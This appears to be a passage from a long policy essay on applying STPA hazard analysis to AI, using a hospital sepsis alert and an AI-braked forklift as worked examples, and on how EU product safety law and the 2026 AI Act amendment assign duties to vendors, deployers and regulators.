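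For the Dutch alert, Rismani and colleagues found nine unsafe control actions in data collection, twelve in model development and twelve in clinical use. The last group included alerts that came too late and alerts that came too often. They recommend finding at least two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe action, which would mean at least 66 to 165 scenarios for this fairly simple alert. A statute can't list all of these, but it could set a few constraints, require an analysis, and leave the details to technical standards. Rismani and colleagues suggest that policymakers could refer to such standards for certain AI products.

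### Loss scenarios, and an improvement that backfires

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. Suppose an alarm sounds for a septic patient and the doctor does nothing. The screen may not show the reason for the alarm, or the doctor may be busy with another emergency. The doctor may also have learned from experience that most alarms are false. The first explanation concerns feedback, the second concerns the power to act, and the third concerns the doctor's process model.

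This step is hard to check because nobody can be sure that a list of explanations is complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A regulator would need a similar structure to judge whether a company's analysis was thorough.

The hospital's figures show how serious the third explanation could be. Suppose the vendor lowers the alarm threshold to miss fewer cases. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 80%. Staff now receive 2,350 alarms instead of 1,350, and fewer than a fifth are true. They lose confidence and act on only 60% of the alarms.

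| | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| True alarms | 400 | 450 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,900 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 30% | 19% |
| Share of alarms that staff act on | 90% | 60% |
| Septic patients treated because of an alarm | 360 | 270 |
| Patients without sepsis whom staff act on | 855 | 1,140 |

The number of septic patients treated because of an alarm is the number of septic patients times the sensitivity times the share of true alarms that staff act on. The new setting produces 450 true alarms, so staff must act on more than 80% of them to treat more septic patients than the 360 treated under the old setting. At 60%, the hospital treats 90 fewer septic patients and acts on alarms for 285 more patients who don't have sepsis. The software works as the vendor intended, and the doctors' loss of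 confidence is understandable. A law requiring a sensitivity of at least 85% would have forced the hospital to use the worse setting.

The fall to 60% is invented, and real staff might react less strongly. The calculation also assumes that staff ignore true and false alarms equally often. If they were good at telling the two apart, they could act on only 60% of alarms and still treat all 450 septic patients. The hospital therefore needs to compare alarms with later diagnoses to find out how staff respond to the true ones.

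### Duties for the vendor, hospital, clinician and regulator

Rismani and colleagues, who adapted STPA, say that the requirements an analysis leads to may be technical, institutional or regulatory. Their guideline does not cover writing those requirements, which is the step that matters most to a legislature.

One way to continue is to turn each unsafe action into a constraint and ask who has all four things a controller needs to enforce it. If nobody does, the law can supply what is missing, usually information or authority. For example, one constraint might be that the ward must not receive more alarms than its staff can properly assess. The doctor can't change the alarm threshold or hire colleagues. The vendor can change the threshold but can't observe the ward. The hospital can observe the ward and controls its staffing, so it should have the main duty. But it can't meet this duty if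 the vendor changes the threshold without telling it, so the vendor needs a supporting duty to notify the hospital of changes and let it keep the old setting.

The same reasoning gives the following duties. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

| Party | Constraint | Feedback it must receive | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Do not train the model on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis; do not change the threshold without the hospital's agreement | True, false and missed alarms at each hospital, and how staff responded | Description of the training data; test results on the hospital's own past records; a log of changes and notices |
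| Hospital | Use the alert only while staff can assess its alarms in time; restore the old setting or suspend the alert if fewer septic patients receive prompt treatment | Error rates and notice of changes from the vendor; delays, ignored alarms and missed cases from the wards | Regular comparison of alarms with final diagnoses; staffing records; reasons for choosing each setting |
| Clinician | Assess the patient within a set time after an alarm; do not take the absence of an alarm as proof that there is no sepsis | The reason for the alarm; the patient's current data; how often alarms on that ward are right | A short note of the assessment and the reason for treating or not treating |
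| Regulator | Require correction or withdrawal when the figures show that patients are worse off | Comparable figures from all hospitals; notices of changes; reports of serious incidents | Published decisions and the time taken to act on reports |

The clinician has to assess the patient after an alarm, but does not have to treat them. If doctors had to treat after every alarm, the more sensitive setting would lead them to treat all 450 septic patients who set one off, but also 1,900 patients without sepsis. The hospital would also have put the software in control of the doctor. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations shift responsibility the other way, from software to staff. When a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, people blame the nurse whose job it has become to catch the mistake. A narrow duty to assess the patient protects clinicians from some of this blame, since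 the hospital remains answerable for the number of alarms and the time available to assess them.

The hospital's duty doesn't include a fixed response rate because the 80% figure came from comparing two particular settings, and another hospital would get a different one. The law could require each hospital to calculate its own figure before accepting a change, and to record what it will do if the response rate falls below that figure. The hospital should also count unnecessary treatment. If staff acted on 80% of alarms under the new setting, they would treat as many septic patients as before but also act on alarms for 665 more patients who don't have sepsis.

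Lists of safety duties don't usually include the regulator, but small hospitals in particular need it to have a duty. A hospital with 50 septic patients a year would have about 40 true alarms under the original setting. If the share that staff acted on fell from 90% to 80%, the difference would be four patients, which could easily be due to chance. A regulator that combines figures from many hospitals can detect such a change, provided that they all measure it in the same way.

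### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

Engineers have older methods that could also produce lists of requirements. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the functions of a product or the steps of a process and asks how each could fail. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

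An analyst applying FMEA to the hospital alert might score a missed case of sepsis 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 180. If the vendor's new threshold halves the number of missed alarms and so reduces the likelihood score to 2, the result falls to 90, which looks like a clear improvement. The analyst could list "doctor ignores alarm" as another failure, but the method scores each failure separately and does not prompt the analyst to ask whether fixing one will make another worse.

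A simple fault tree has a similar weakness. A septic patient can go untreated because no alarm sounds or because staff ignore the alarm. An analyst who treats these failures as independent and assumes that staff will still act on 90% of alarms would expect the new setting to lead to treatment for 90% of 90% of the 500 patients, or 405. The true figure in the example is 270. Kroll and colleagues criticise this habit of multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, which can make a serious risk look small enough to ignore.

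A good analyst using a fault tree could include the link between the number of alarms and how staff respond, and would then get the right answer. With STPA, someone is more likely to notice the link, because the diagram shows the alarms, the doctors and the feedback together. But STPA doesn't calculate how many patients would be affected or rank the scenarios. The hospital would still need data to estimate the number of patients, and a regulator with a limited number of inspectors would still need a way to set priorities.

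*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with FMEA on a text-to-image tool. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such tools, and applied both methods at three stages.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
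| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the tool | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are equal, but the two methods did not find all the same problems. Both revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, including those from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the risk that ethics staff would send their requirements to the product team too late. This kind of result should be especially useful to a legislature that wants to impose duties on organisations. Rismani and colleagues also suggest starting STPA earlier than FMEA, since it is often harder to change how the parts of a system work together than to change one part or step.

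The comparison has three limits. The same person led both analyses, so what that person learned from one could have influenced the other. The lists were not meant to be complete, so the totals can't show which method finds more. None of the researchers had ten years of experience in safety engineering, and experts might have got better results from either method.

### Tests of the method on AI

Before that comparison, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them managed, assessed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique, alternating which came first. They spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten minutes discussing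 it.

The practitioners liked the structure of both methods. They thought STPA was better at connecting an AI system with the people around it, but that it would need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager said that a company would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Some wondered how either method could work for a model with no defined use. Because the practitioners had only a short introduction to the methods, their answers are better evidence of what they expect than of how well the methods work. Their accounts of their existing jobs may be more useful to a legislature. Ethics reviews were sometimes optional, the people who found a problem often had no power to fix it, and a programme manager described colleagues who worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" An analysis that assigns each constraint to someone with the power to enforce it would address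 that worry.

Rismani and colleagues went further in 2024 with full analyses of the Dutch sepsis alert, an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, and the use of image generators for storyboards. They concluded that unsafe control actions needed little adaptation for AI, but that analysts should add a kind of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system does faster than its safeguards change. The hospital's new threshold is a small example. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The work shows that a trained person can apply STPA to three quite different AI systems, but not that another analyst would find the same hazards or that patients would be safer afterwards.

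*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) is an empirical study of how lessons from system safety could make public-sector machine-learning systems safer. According to TU Delft's summary, *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024), the aim was to prevent discrimination and large-scale mistakes that harm citizens. Kroll and colleagues cite the study to support the claim that people who understand how accidents arise in whole systems can recommend better remedies. That claim is relevant to choosing legal duties, but it does not show whether harm falls once an agency adopts them.

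*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* shows how such an analysis can test a proposed remedy. The paper covers a model that officials in a major Dutch city once used to help detect welfare fraud. It identifies five types of hazard that could have followed the model's introduction and examines whether methods of explaining the model's decisions would have helped with each. A legislature could test a proposed duty the same way. At the hospital, a duty to explain each alarm would help a doctor who doesn't understand it, but would do much less for one who has no time to read the explanation.

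The best evidence of practical benefit comes from outside AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes the method for the most capable AI models, describes a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects that would probably have led to the prevention of at least four major incidents if they had been found earlier. That is an impressive result, but it is a judgement made in hindsight about services that already existed. The pilot also gives some idea of the time required. The 2023 comparison took only 10 to 12 hours for each method at each stage, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and a company with a legal duty to be thorough should expect to spend much longer.

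### Passing the analysis and being safe

Kroll and colleagues favour applying Leveson's ideas to AI, but they warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed such an analysis, especially a very detailed one. Their warning is about STAMP, Leveson's model of how accidents happen, but it also applies to STPA, which is based on STAMP. An analysis is valid only for the system as the analyst has drawn it, and any drawing leaves things out. Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of their diagram of the Dutch alert to keep it simple, although they noted that both would probably be involved. That was reasonable in a research paper, but if a hospital derived its legal duties from the same diagram, nobody would have a duty to give nurses the information or time they need, even though a nurse might be the first to see an alarm.

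An analyst also has to replace the things that matter with things a hospital can measure. The software might record that staff have "acted on" an alarm whenever someone clicks a button. If the law requires a response rate above 80%, staff will learn to click, and the recorded rate could reach 90% while fewer patients receive treatment. Kroll and colleagues describe similar behaviour in other fields, where organisations produce the documents a rule requires without reducing any risk. They also note that researchers have rarely tested whether the documentation now common in AI improves safety.

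The law can reduce this danger by treating the analysis as a means of meeting the duty rather than as the duty itself. The hospital would have to show that septic patients receive treatment in time, measured by their diagnoses and medical records, not by clicks. It would also have to write down and check the assumptions behind its analysis, including the assumption that 5% of patients have sepsis. If the hospital moved the alert to a ward where only 2% do, 10,000 patients would produce 160 true alarms and 980 false ones. Only 14% of alarms would be true, a lower share than under the setting that staff stopped trusting, even though the software would be the same. The duty should therefore require a new analysis when the patients, the staff or the hospital's rules change, as well as when the vendor updates the product.

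Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds should work separately and compare their lists. This would catch some omissions but cost more, and analysts with the same training may overlook the same things. So the hospital should also accept reports from nurses, patients and families about problems that no analyst predicted.

More duties do not always make a system safer. Kroll and colleagues describe a long dispute about whether extra controls prevent accidents or make systems so complicated that they cause new ones. For example, a hospital could respond to ignored alarms by adding a reminder for each one, but this would create more alarms and make the problem worse. Leveson argues, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Where possible, engineers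 should redesign the system to remove the hazard.

Some questions are also outside the method's scope. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis might make the software slightly safer, but it would not settle whether anyone should automate that judgement. A legislature that objects to the use itself will have to prohibit it directly, because a developer could complete every step of STPA and still sell a product the legislature does not want.

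## Product safety law and the limits of the product

A company can sell an AI system without a hazard analysis unless a law makes the analysis a condition of sale. European product safety law sets such conditions for goods including lifts, toys and medical devices. Most of these laws share a structure called the New Legislative Framework, which the AI Act also uses.

### From essential requirements to the CE mark

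*The Blue Guide* (Deli-Vidács, 2024) traces the structure back to the "Old Approach", under which EU legislation contained very detailed technical rules. The New Approach of 1985 reduced the legislation to essential requirements and left details, such as the thickness of a machine guard, to standards. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 made the rules on testing, accreditation and market surveillance more coherent, and the EU adopted a new regulation on market surveillance in 2019.

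The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is a typical example. It will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The framework has six steps:

1. **Essential requirements.** The legislature sets mandatory results without prescribing how to achieve them. For example, a machine must not start unexpectedly.
2. **Harmonised standards.** The European Commission asks one of three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write technical specifications that satisfy the requirements. If it approves the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
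3. **Presumption of conformity.** If a manufacturer follows a published standard, the authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can choose another solution, but must then show that it works.
4. **Conformity assessment.** The manufacturer can often carry out the assessment itself, but some products need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.
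5. **CE mark.** The manufacturer puts this mark on the product to declare that it conforms. Member states may not then obstruct the sale of a conforming product for reasons that the regulation covers.
6. **Market surveillance.** National authorities can have unsafe products withdrawn from the supply chain or recalled from users.

Parts of the regulation resemble Leveson's approach. The manufacturer must define the limits of the machine, identify its hazards, and estimate and evaluate the risks. It must then reduce those risks in a fixed order, first by designing hazards out, then by adding protective measures, and finally by warning users about the remaining risks. But the regulation defines a hazard more narrowly than Leveson does, as a potential source of injury such as a moving blade.

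### How the AI Act uses the framework

Three definitions determine what the AI Act covers and when. The *intended purpose* of an AI system is the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use. Under the European Commission's copy of Article 3, the evidence for this purpose includes the instructions, technical documentation, and advertising and sales statements. A provider therefore can't document a narrow use for assessors while advertising a wide one to customers. But the provider still chooses the purpose, and so strongly influences what is assessed.

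*Placing on the market* means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free of charge. The Act separately covers *putting into service*, which includes a provider's own use, so a company can't avoid the rules by building a system only for itself.

A *safety component* is a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The July 2026 amendment added that a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar matters, unless its failure would endanger people.

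The third definition matters because of Article 6(1), which makes AI in regulated products high-risk. Guidance from the European Commission reads the article as two conditions, both of which must hold:

- The AI is intended as a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- That product has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party.

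The guidance gives a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area as an example of a safety component. AI that times the closing of lift doors can also be a safety component, even if the provider intends it only to make the lift efficient, because a malfunction could injure someone. AI that recommends music in a toy is not a safety component.

High-risk AI must meet essential requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most products in Annex I, the provider shows compliance as part of the product's existing conformity assessment. For example, a notified body examining a medical device would also examine its AI.

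### The boundary around the product

System safety engineers object to setting safety requirements for the product alone, because accidents arise from how a product interacts with people and other machines. Product law already covers some of these interactions. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to plan for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". They must also avoid designs that make an operator concentrate on monitoring for long periods, which fits the research on why people make poor backups for automation. If several machines work together as a unit, the regulation treats them as one machine and requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of their interactions, which is close to what the English reactor needed.

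The EU Machinery Regulation places duties only on companies that make or trade machinery, not on businesses that merely use it. Article 5 lets member states set rules to protect workers who use machinery, provided that these rules don't allow modifications incompatible with the regulation. The manufacturer must therefore anticipate workplace conditions, while other laws have to govern the people who run the workplace. The AI Act also gives duties to deployers, and to that extent it is more than a product law.

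### The moment of sale

Another objection is that the law tests a product when it is sold, although its safety can change later. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to aim to eliminate risks throughout a machine's foreseeable lifetime, from transport to scrapping. If they intend a machine's behaviour to evolve, they must also assess any resulting hazards they can foresee at the time of sale. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale.

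Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider in place of the original one. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. Deployers with little bargaining power lack this kind of information, but the duty helps only companies that become providers. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

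The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change to the machine. A change in its surroundings, such as new staff or a busier workplace, doesn't count, even if it makes the machine more dangerous. So the objection is correct about the changes that concerned Rasmussen most.

The AI Act's transitional rule is an even stronger example for the critics. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. A hospital could buy such a device years after the deadline and get one that nobody had assessed under the Act. The rule spares manufacturers from reassessing old designs, but the danger to a patient doesn't depend on when the first unit was sold. Systems intended for public authorities must comply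 by 2 August 2030, even if their designs haven't changed.

### Technical standards and context

The remaining objection is that a technical standard can't capture the context in which people will use a product. A standard for the sepsis alert, for example, could specify how to measure its sensitivity, but not how many alarms a particular ward can handle.

Standards are only one part of the product law framework. They are voluntary, but manufacturers must meet the essential requirements and assess the risks of their own product in its intended use. A standard can help with this assessment by requiring manufacturers to describe the conditions under which they tested the product, so that buyers can compare those conditions with their own.

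This is a good answer for manufacturers who take the risk assessment seriously. But because following the standard earns a presumption of conformity, manufacturers have less reason to look for dangers that the standard leaves out. If a standard for vision systems covered poor lighting but not partly hidden people, a manufacturer could pass every test without learning how its system handles partly hidden people. Authorities can object to a defective standard, but only after somebody notices the gap.

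### What a system duty would find hard to match

Product law makes the manufacturer responsible, and defines the manufacturer as whoever makes the product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. An inspector therefore doesn't have to reconstruct a control structure to find out whom to approach. A duty on the whole system leaves it unclear who is responsible, as it did with the English reactor.

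The framework also lets a company sell throughout the EU after completing the procedure once. A duty that depended on each workplace could not allow this, because a machine might be safe in one factory and unsafe in another. Manufacturers would reasonably want to know what they had to prove before shipping a machine.

Finally, standard tests produce evidence that buyers and authorities can compare. Two analysts using STPA may find different hazards in the same system, which makes it harder for a regulator to treat competitors equally. These advantages are good reasons to keep product duties, but such duties may not be enough.

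### A forklift that fails to recognise a pedestrian

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a case that tests both views. A warehouse worker drives a forklift with AI that is meant to detect imminent collisions and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The AI doesn't recognise the colleague, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

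Much also depends on the warehouse, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the AI takes 0.3 seconds to apply the brakes and a driver takes one second, and that braking then slows the truck by 3 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed times the reaction time, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration.

| Speed of the truck | Distance if the AI brakes | Distance if only the driver brakes |
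|---|---|---|
| 2 metres per second | 1.3 metres | 2.7 metres |
| 3 metres per second | 2.4 metres | 4.5 metres |
| 4 metres per second | 3.9 metres | 6.7 metres |

If the colleague appears 3 metres ahead of a truck moving at 3 metres per second, only the AI can prevent a collision. Good recognition could then save a life, so it makes sense to require the manufacturer to prove that the AI recognises people well. At 2 metres per second the driver can stop in time without the AI, so its failure does no harm. At 4 metres per second even an AI that recognises everybody would stop the truck too late.

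The figures are invented, but others would show the same pattern. The brake could also make drivers less careful. If a driver trusts it and speeds up from 3 to 4 metres per second, the truck will hit a person whom the AI could have saved at the lower speed. An engineer using STPA would therefore look for limits on speed near blind corners and on where staff may stack boxes. The manufacturer can fit a speed limiter and publish stopping distances, but the warehouse operator knows where the blind corners are.

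The Machinery Regulation deals with only part of this. It requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. It is unclear whether a missed pedestrian is such an error, since an AI that misses one person in a thousand may be working to its specification. The explicit requirement about detecting people covers autonomous machines, which must have detection devices, work in an enclosed zone, or both, so a truck with a driver doesn't need such a device.

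A lot then depends on what "self-evolving behaviour" means. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summary explains that a third party must assess six categories of product, including machine-learning safety components with such behaviour. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define the term. It might cover only AI that keeps learning after sale, or also the much more common kind that learns during development and then stays fixed. If the term excludes fixed models, one sold as a separate device for detecting people would still fall into another listed category, with different assessment procedures, but one built into the truck might fall into neither category.

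The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy to record data about the decisions of their safety software and keep it for a year. However, the data is only for a national authority to check conformity. Even if the truck had recorded everything, the regulation would give Ståhl and Romani's safety representative no right to the data.

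| Cause of the accident | Under the Machinery Regulation | With an added duty on the system |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses a person in plain view | The manufacturer must assess and reduce the risk | The warehouse also reports missed people to the manufacturer |
| Boxes hide people until the last moment | The manufacturer considers foreseeable conditions and warns of remaining risks | The warehouse clears the corner or limits speed there |
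| Drivers rely on the brake and go faster | The manufacturer considers predictable behaviour | The warehouse monitors speeds and acts on what it finds |
| Nobody can explain the failure | An authority can request a log, if the truck had to keep one | The employer and safety representative can also see it |

Workplace safety law may already require some of the measures in the last column, but the warehouse can't set a sensible speed limit unless the manufacturer tells it how quickly the AI reacts and when it fails. In this example, the system view reveals more of the dangers, but several of its remedies work only if the manufacturer has duties under product safety law.

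### Machinery after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act was going to add its own high-risk requirements to those in machinery law, but the European Union's amending regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, mainly Article 6(1), an article on testing in real-world conditions, and some final provisions. AI in a forklift can therefore still be "high-risk" under Article 6(1), but the Act's duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly. The regulation's stated reasons for the move are the overlap between the Act and machinery law and the particular nature of the machinery sector.

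In return, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. It has to do so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must:

- reflect the AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk AI, from risk management to cybersecurity
- reflect its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents
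- ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act
- apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. They blame lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and the amending regulation supports this, since it describes three articles that let companies combine the Act's procedures with existing ones. Ståhl and Romani want the Commission to act well before the deadline and publish a timetable.

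Their complaint about the two years is weaker than it looks. The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all products from August 2027 to August 2028, so medical device manufacturers don't have to meet them before then either. Moving machinery to Section B creates an additional gap only if the Commission is late. If it is, nothing in the regulation would restore the AI Act's duties for machinery in the meantime.

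They also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which is too strong. The regulation already requires decision logs for some machines, and manufacturers must protect safety software against corruption and foreseeable attacks. But it has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data, which would be the most relevant rules if the forklift's training images included few people who were crouching or partly hidden.

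A more serious loss for the warehouse is Article 26 of the AI Act, which contains the deployer's duties and is missing from the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. These duties include assigning competent people to oversee the AI, monitoring how it works, and informing workers before using it. The delegated acts will amend an annex about the design and construction of machinery, which is an unlikely place for duties on employers. The amendment has therefore removed the part of the AI Act that came closest to a duty on the wider system.

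The forklift's AI might even fall outside the new requirements, which will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). If "self-evolving" excludes fixed models, and nothing else about the truck requires third-party assessment, its AI brake won't meet the article's second condition. Ståhl and Romani worry instead that legislators might further narrow the definition of a safety component to exclude AI-supported braking. The present definition includes a brake intended to prevent collisions. A manufacturer might market the brake as a driving aid and argue that when it fails, the truck is just an ordinary forklift. That argument would be weak if drivers had come to rely on the brake, but establishing whether they had would require evidence from the warehouse.

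Other critics think the EU has done too little to reduce the burden on companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is hard to accept for machinery, at least until the delegated acts appear, because manufacturers no longer face the Act's duties directly. It is fairer for most other products, whose manufacturers mainly got more time to comply.

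| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation entered into force |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans began to apply to AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where other product laws protect people well enough to limit the AI Act's duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for stand-alone AI systems |
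| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products, and the delegated acts on machinery must apply |

The 2027 deadline could matter as much as the change to machinery. It applies to the Commission's power to limit particular duties for products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, if another law gives equal or better protection. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection.

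### The delayed standards

The AI Act's standards still matter for the forklift. Until there are specific standards for AI in machinery, a manufacturer's AI will be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's new requirements if the manufacturer follows the relevant AI Act standards. Ståhl and Romani accept that this provides some continuity, but point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

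CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission requested standards from them in 2023 and revised the request in 2025, when the work was well behind schedule. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations adopted exceptional measures in October 2025, including assigning six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. In November 2025, the drafts were still at different stages of maturity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

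The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after CEN and CENELEC publish the standards, the Commission will check whether each one accurately reflects the Act, and that only a reference in the Official Journal will give manufacturers the presumption of conformity. Delay affects manufacturers that want to assess their own products, which some product laws allow if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. If such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use this option only if it also applies standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's essential requirements. Without them it will need a notified body.

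### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

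The European Commission's reply describes standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. The Commission can't dictate technical content, but it says it supervises the process closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small businesses and groups that represent society. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to an unsatisfactory standard, and the European Parliament and member states can object to one after publication.

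These controls do constrain the result, but they don't settle who dominates the drafting. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission's digital department replied that it held no documents showing them. Without that information, outsiders can't confirm the charge and the Commission can't convincingly refute it. The Commission would also struggle to notice if the experts had all overlooked a danger because they worked for similar companies.

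Trade unions do take part, and the ETUC attended the committee's meeting in November 2025. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to make the work more accessible, but it warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body. A future standard might specify how reliably an AI brake must recognise pedestrians, and so how many failures are acceptable. Under these rules, most forklift drivers could not read the minutes of the meetings where experts discussed that number, or find out which companies the experts worked for.

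## Risk-based regulation and the question of acceptable risk

Any law that allows forklifts accepts some risk, and risk-based regulation is mainly concerned with how much. The term covers two practices. One is for a legislature or regulator to sort activities by risk and give the riskier ones stricter duties or more inspections. The other is for the law to require each company to find and reduce the risks of its own activity. Mahler drew a similar distinction in *Between risk management and proportionality* (2022), separating the proposed AI Act's "clearly defined risk-based approach" from the other risk-based approaches in the proposal.

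If legislators put a dangerous use of AI in the wrong risk category, its provider may have no duties at all. A company that manages its risks badly still has duties, and probably extensive documentation, but the danger remains. Hazard analysis mainly helps with the second problem, because someone has to choose which systems to analyse before the analysis can begin.

### Kaminski's four models

Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) identifies four models of risk regulation that lawmakers have borrowed for AI, often without saying which one they meant. The last column of the table applies each model to an algorithm that helps a welfare agency look for fraud.

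| Model | Origin | How it works | The welfare agency's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US administrative law, 1960s to 1980s | Regulators measure harms and compare costs with benefits | Officials estimate the number and cost of false accusations |
| Democratic oversight | US National Environmental Policy Act | An organisation publishes an assessment before a project starts, so that the public can debate it | The agency publishes its assessment before it uses the algorithm |
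| Allocation of resources by risk | Britain's Hampton Report of 2005 | A regulator scores firms or activities and concentrates on the riskiest | A high score brings frequent inspections |
| Enterprise risk management | Companies' internal practice | An organisation keeps looking for its own risks and reducing them | The agency keeps a list of risks and reviews it regularly |

These models can conflict. Staff may be less frank about a risk if they know that the public will read their assessment, so democratic oversight can weaken enterprise risk management. A purely quantitative assessment may leave out values that the public cares about. Kaminski thinks many disputes over AI laws arise because lawmakers use one model while their critics want another. For example, "impact assessment" can mean either a company's private list of risks or a published report open to objections.

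Kaminski calls the draft AI Act a clear descendant of the British model, with additions from product law. The Act does resemble that model, but it goes further by using risk to determine which legal duties exist. Under the Hampton approach, a regulator scores firms mainly to decide where to send inspectors. The regulator can also change a firm's score, whereas the legislature wrote most of the AI Act's risk categories into the Act itself. The Act also requires enterprise risk management, in that providers of high-risk systems must manage their own risks.

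The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is almost entirely a form of enterprise risk management. NIST based it on its earlier cybersecurity framework. It is voluntary and groups a company's work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). It doesn't sort AI uses into legal categories, so each company has to decide which of its systems deserve the most attention.

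All four models share some weaknesses. In Kaminski's view, risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology, and then tries to make it less harmful. It also copes badly with harms that are hard to quantify, and it can make a political choice look like a technical one. Hazard analysis doesn't have to assume adoption because, as Dobbe notes, it can lead to the conclusion that an organisation shouldn't use AI for the task. But somebody still has to decide which losses count, so hazard analysis can also make a political choice look technical.

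### The tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. It treats general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
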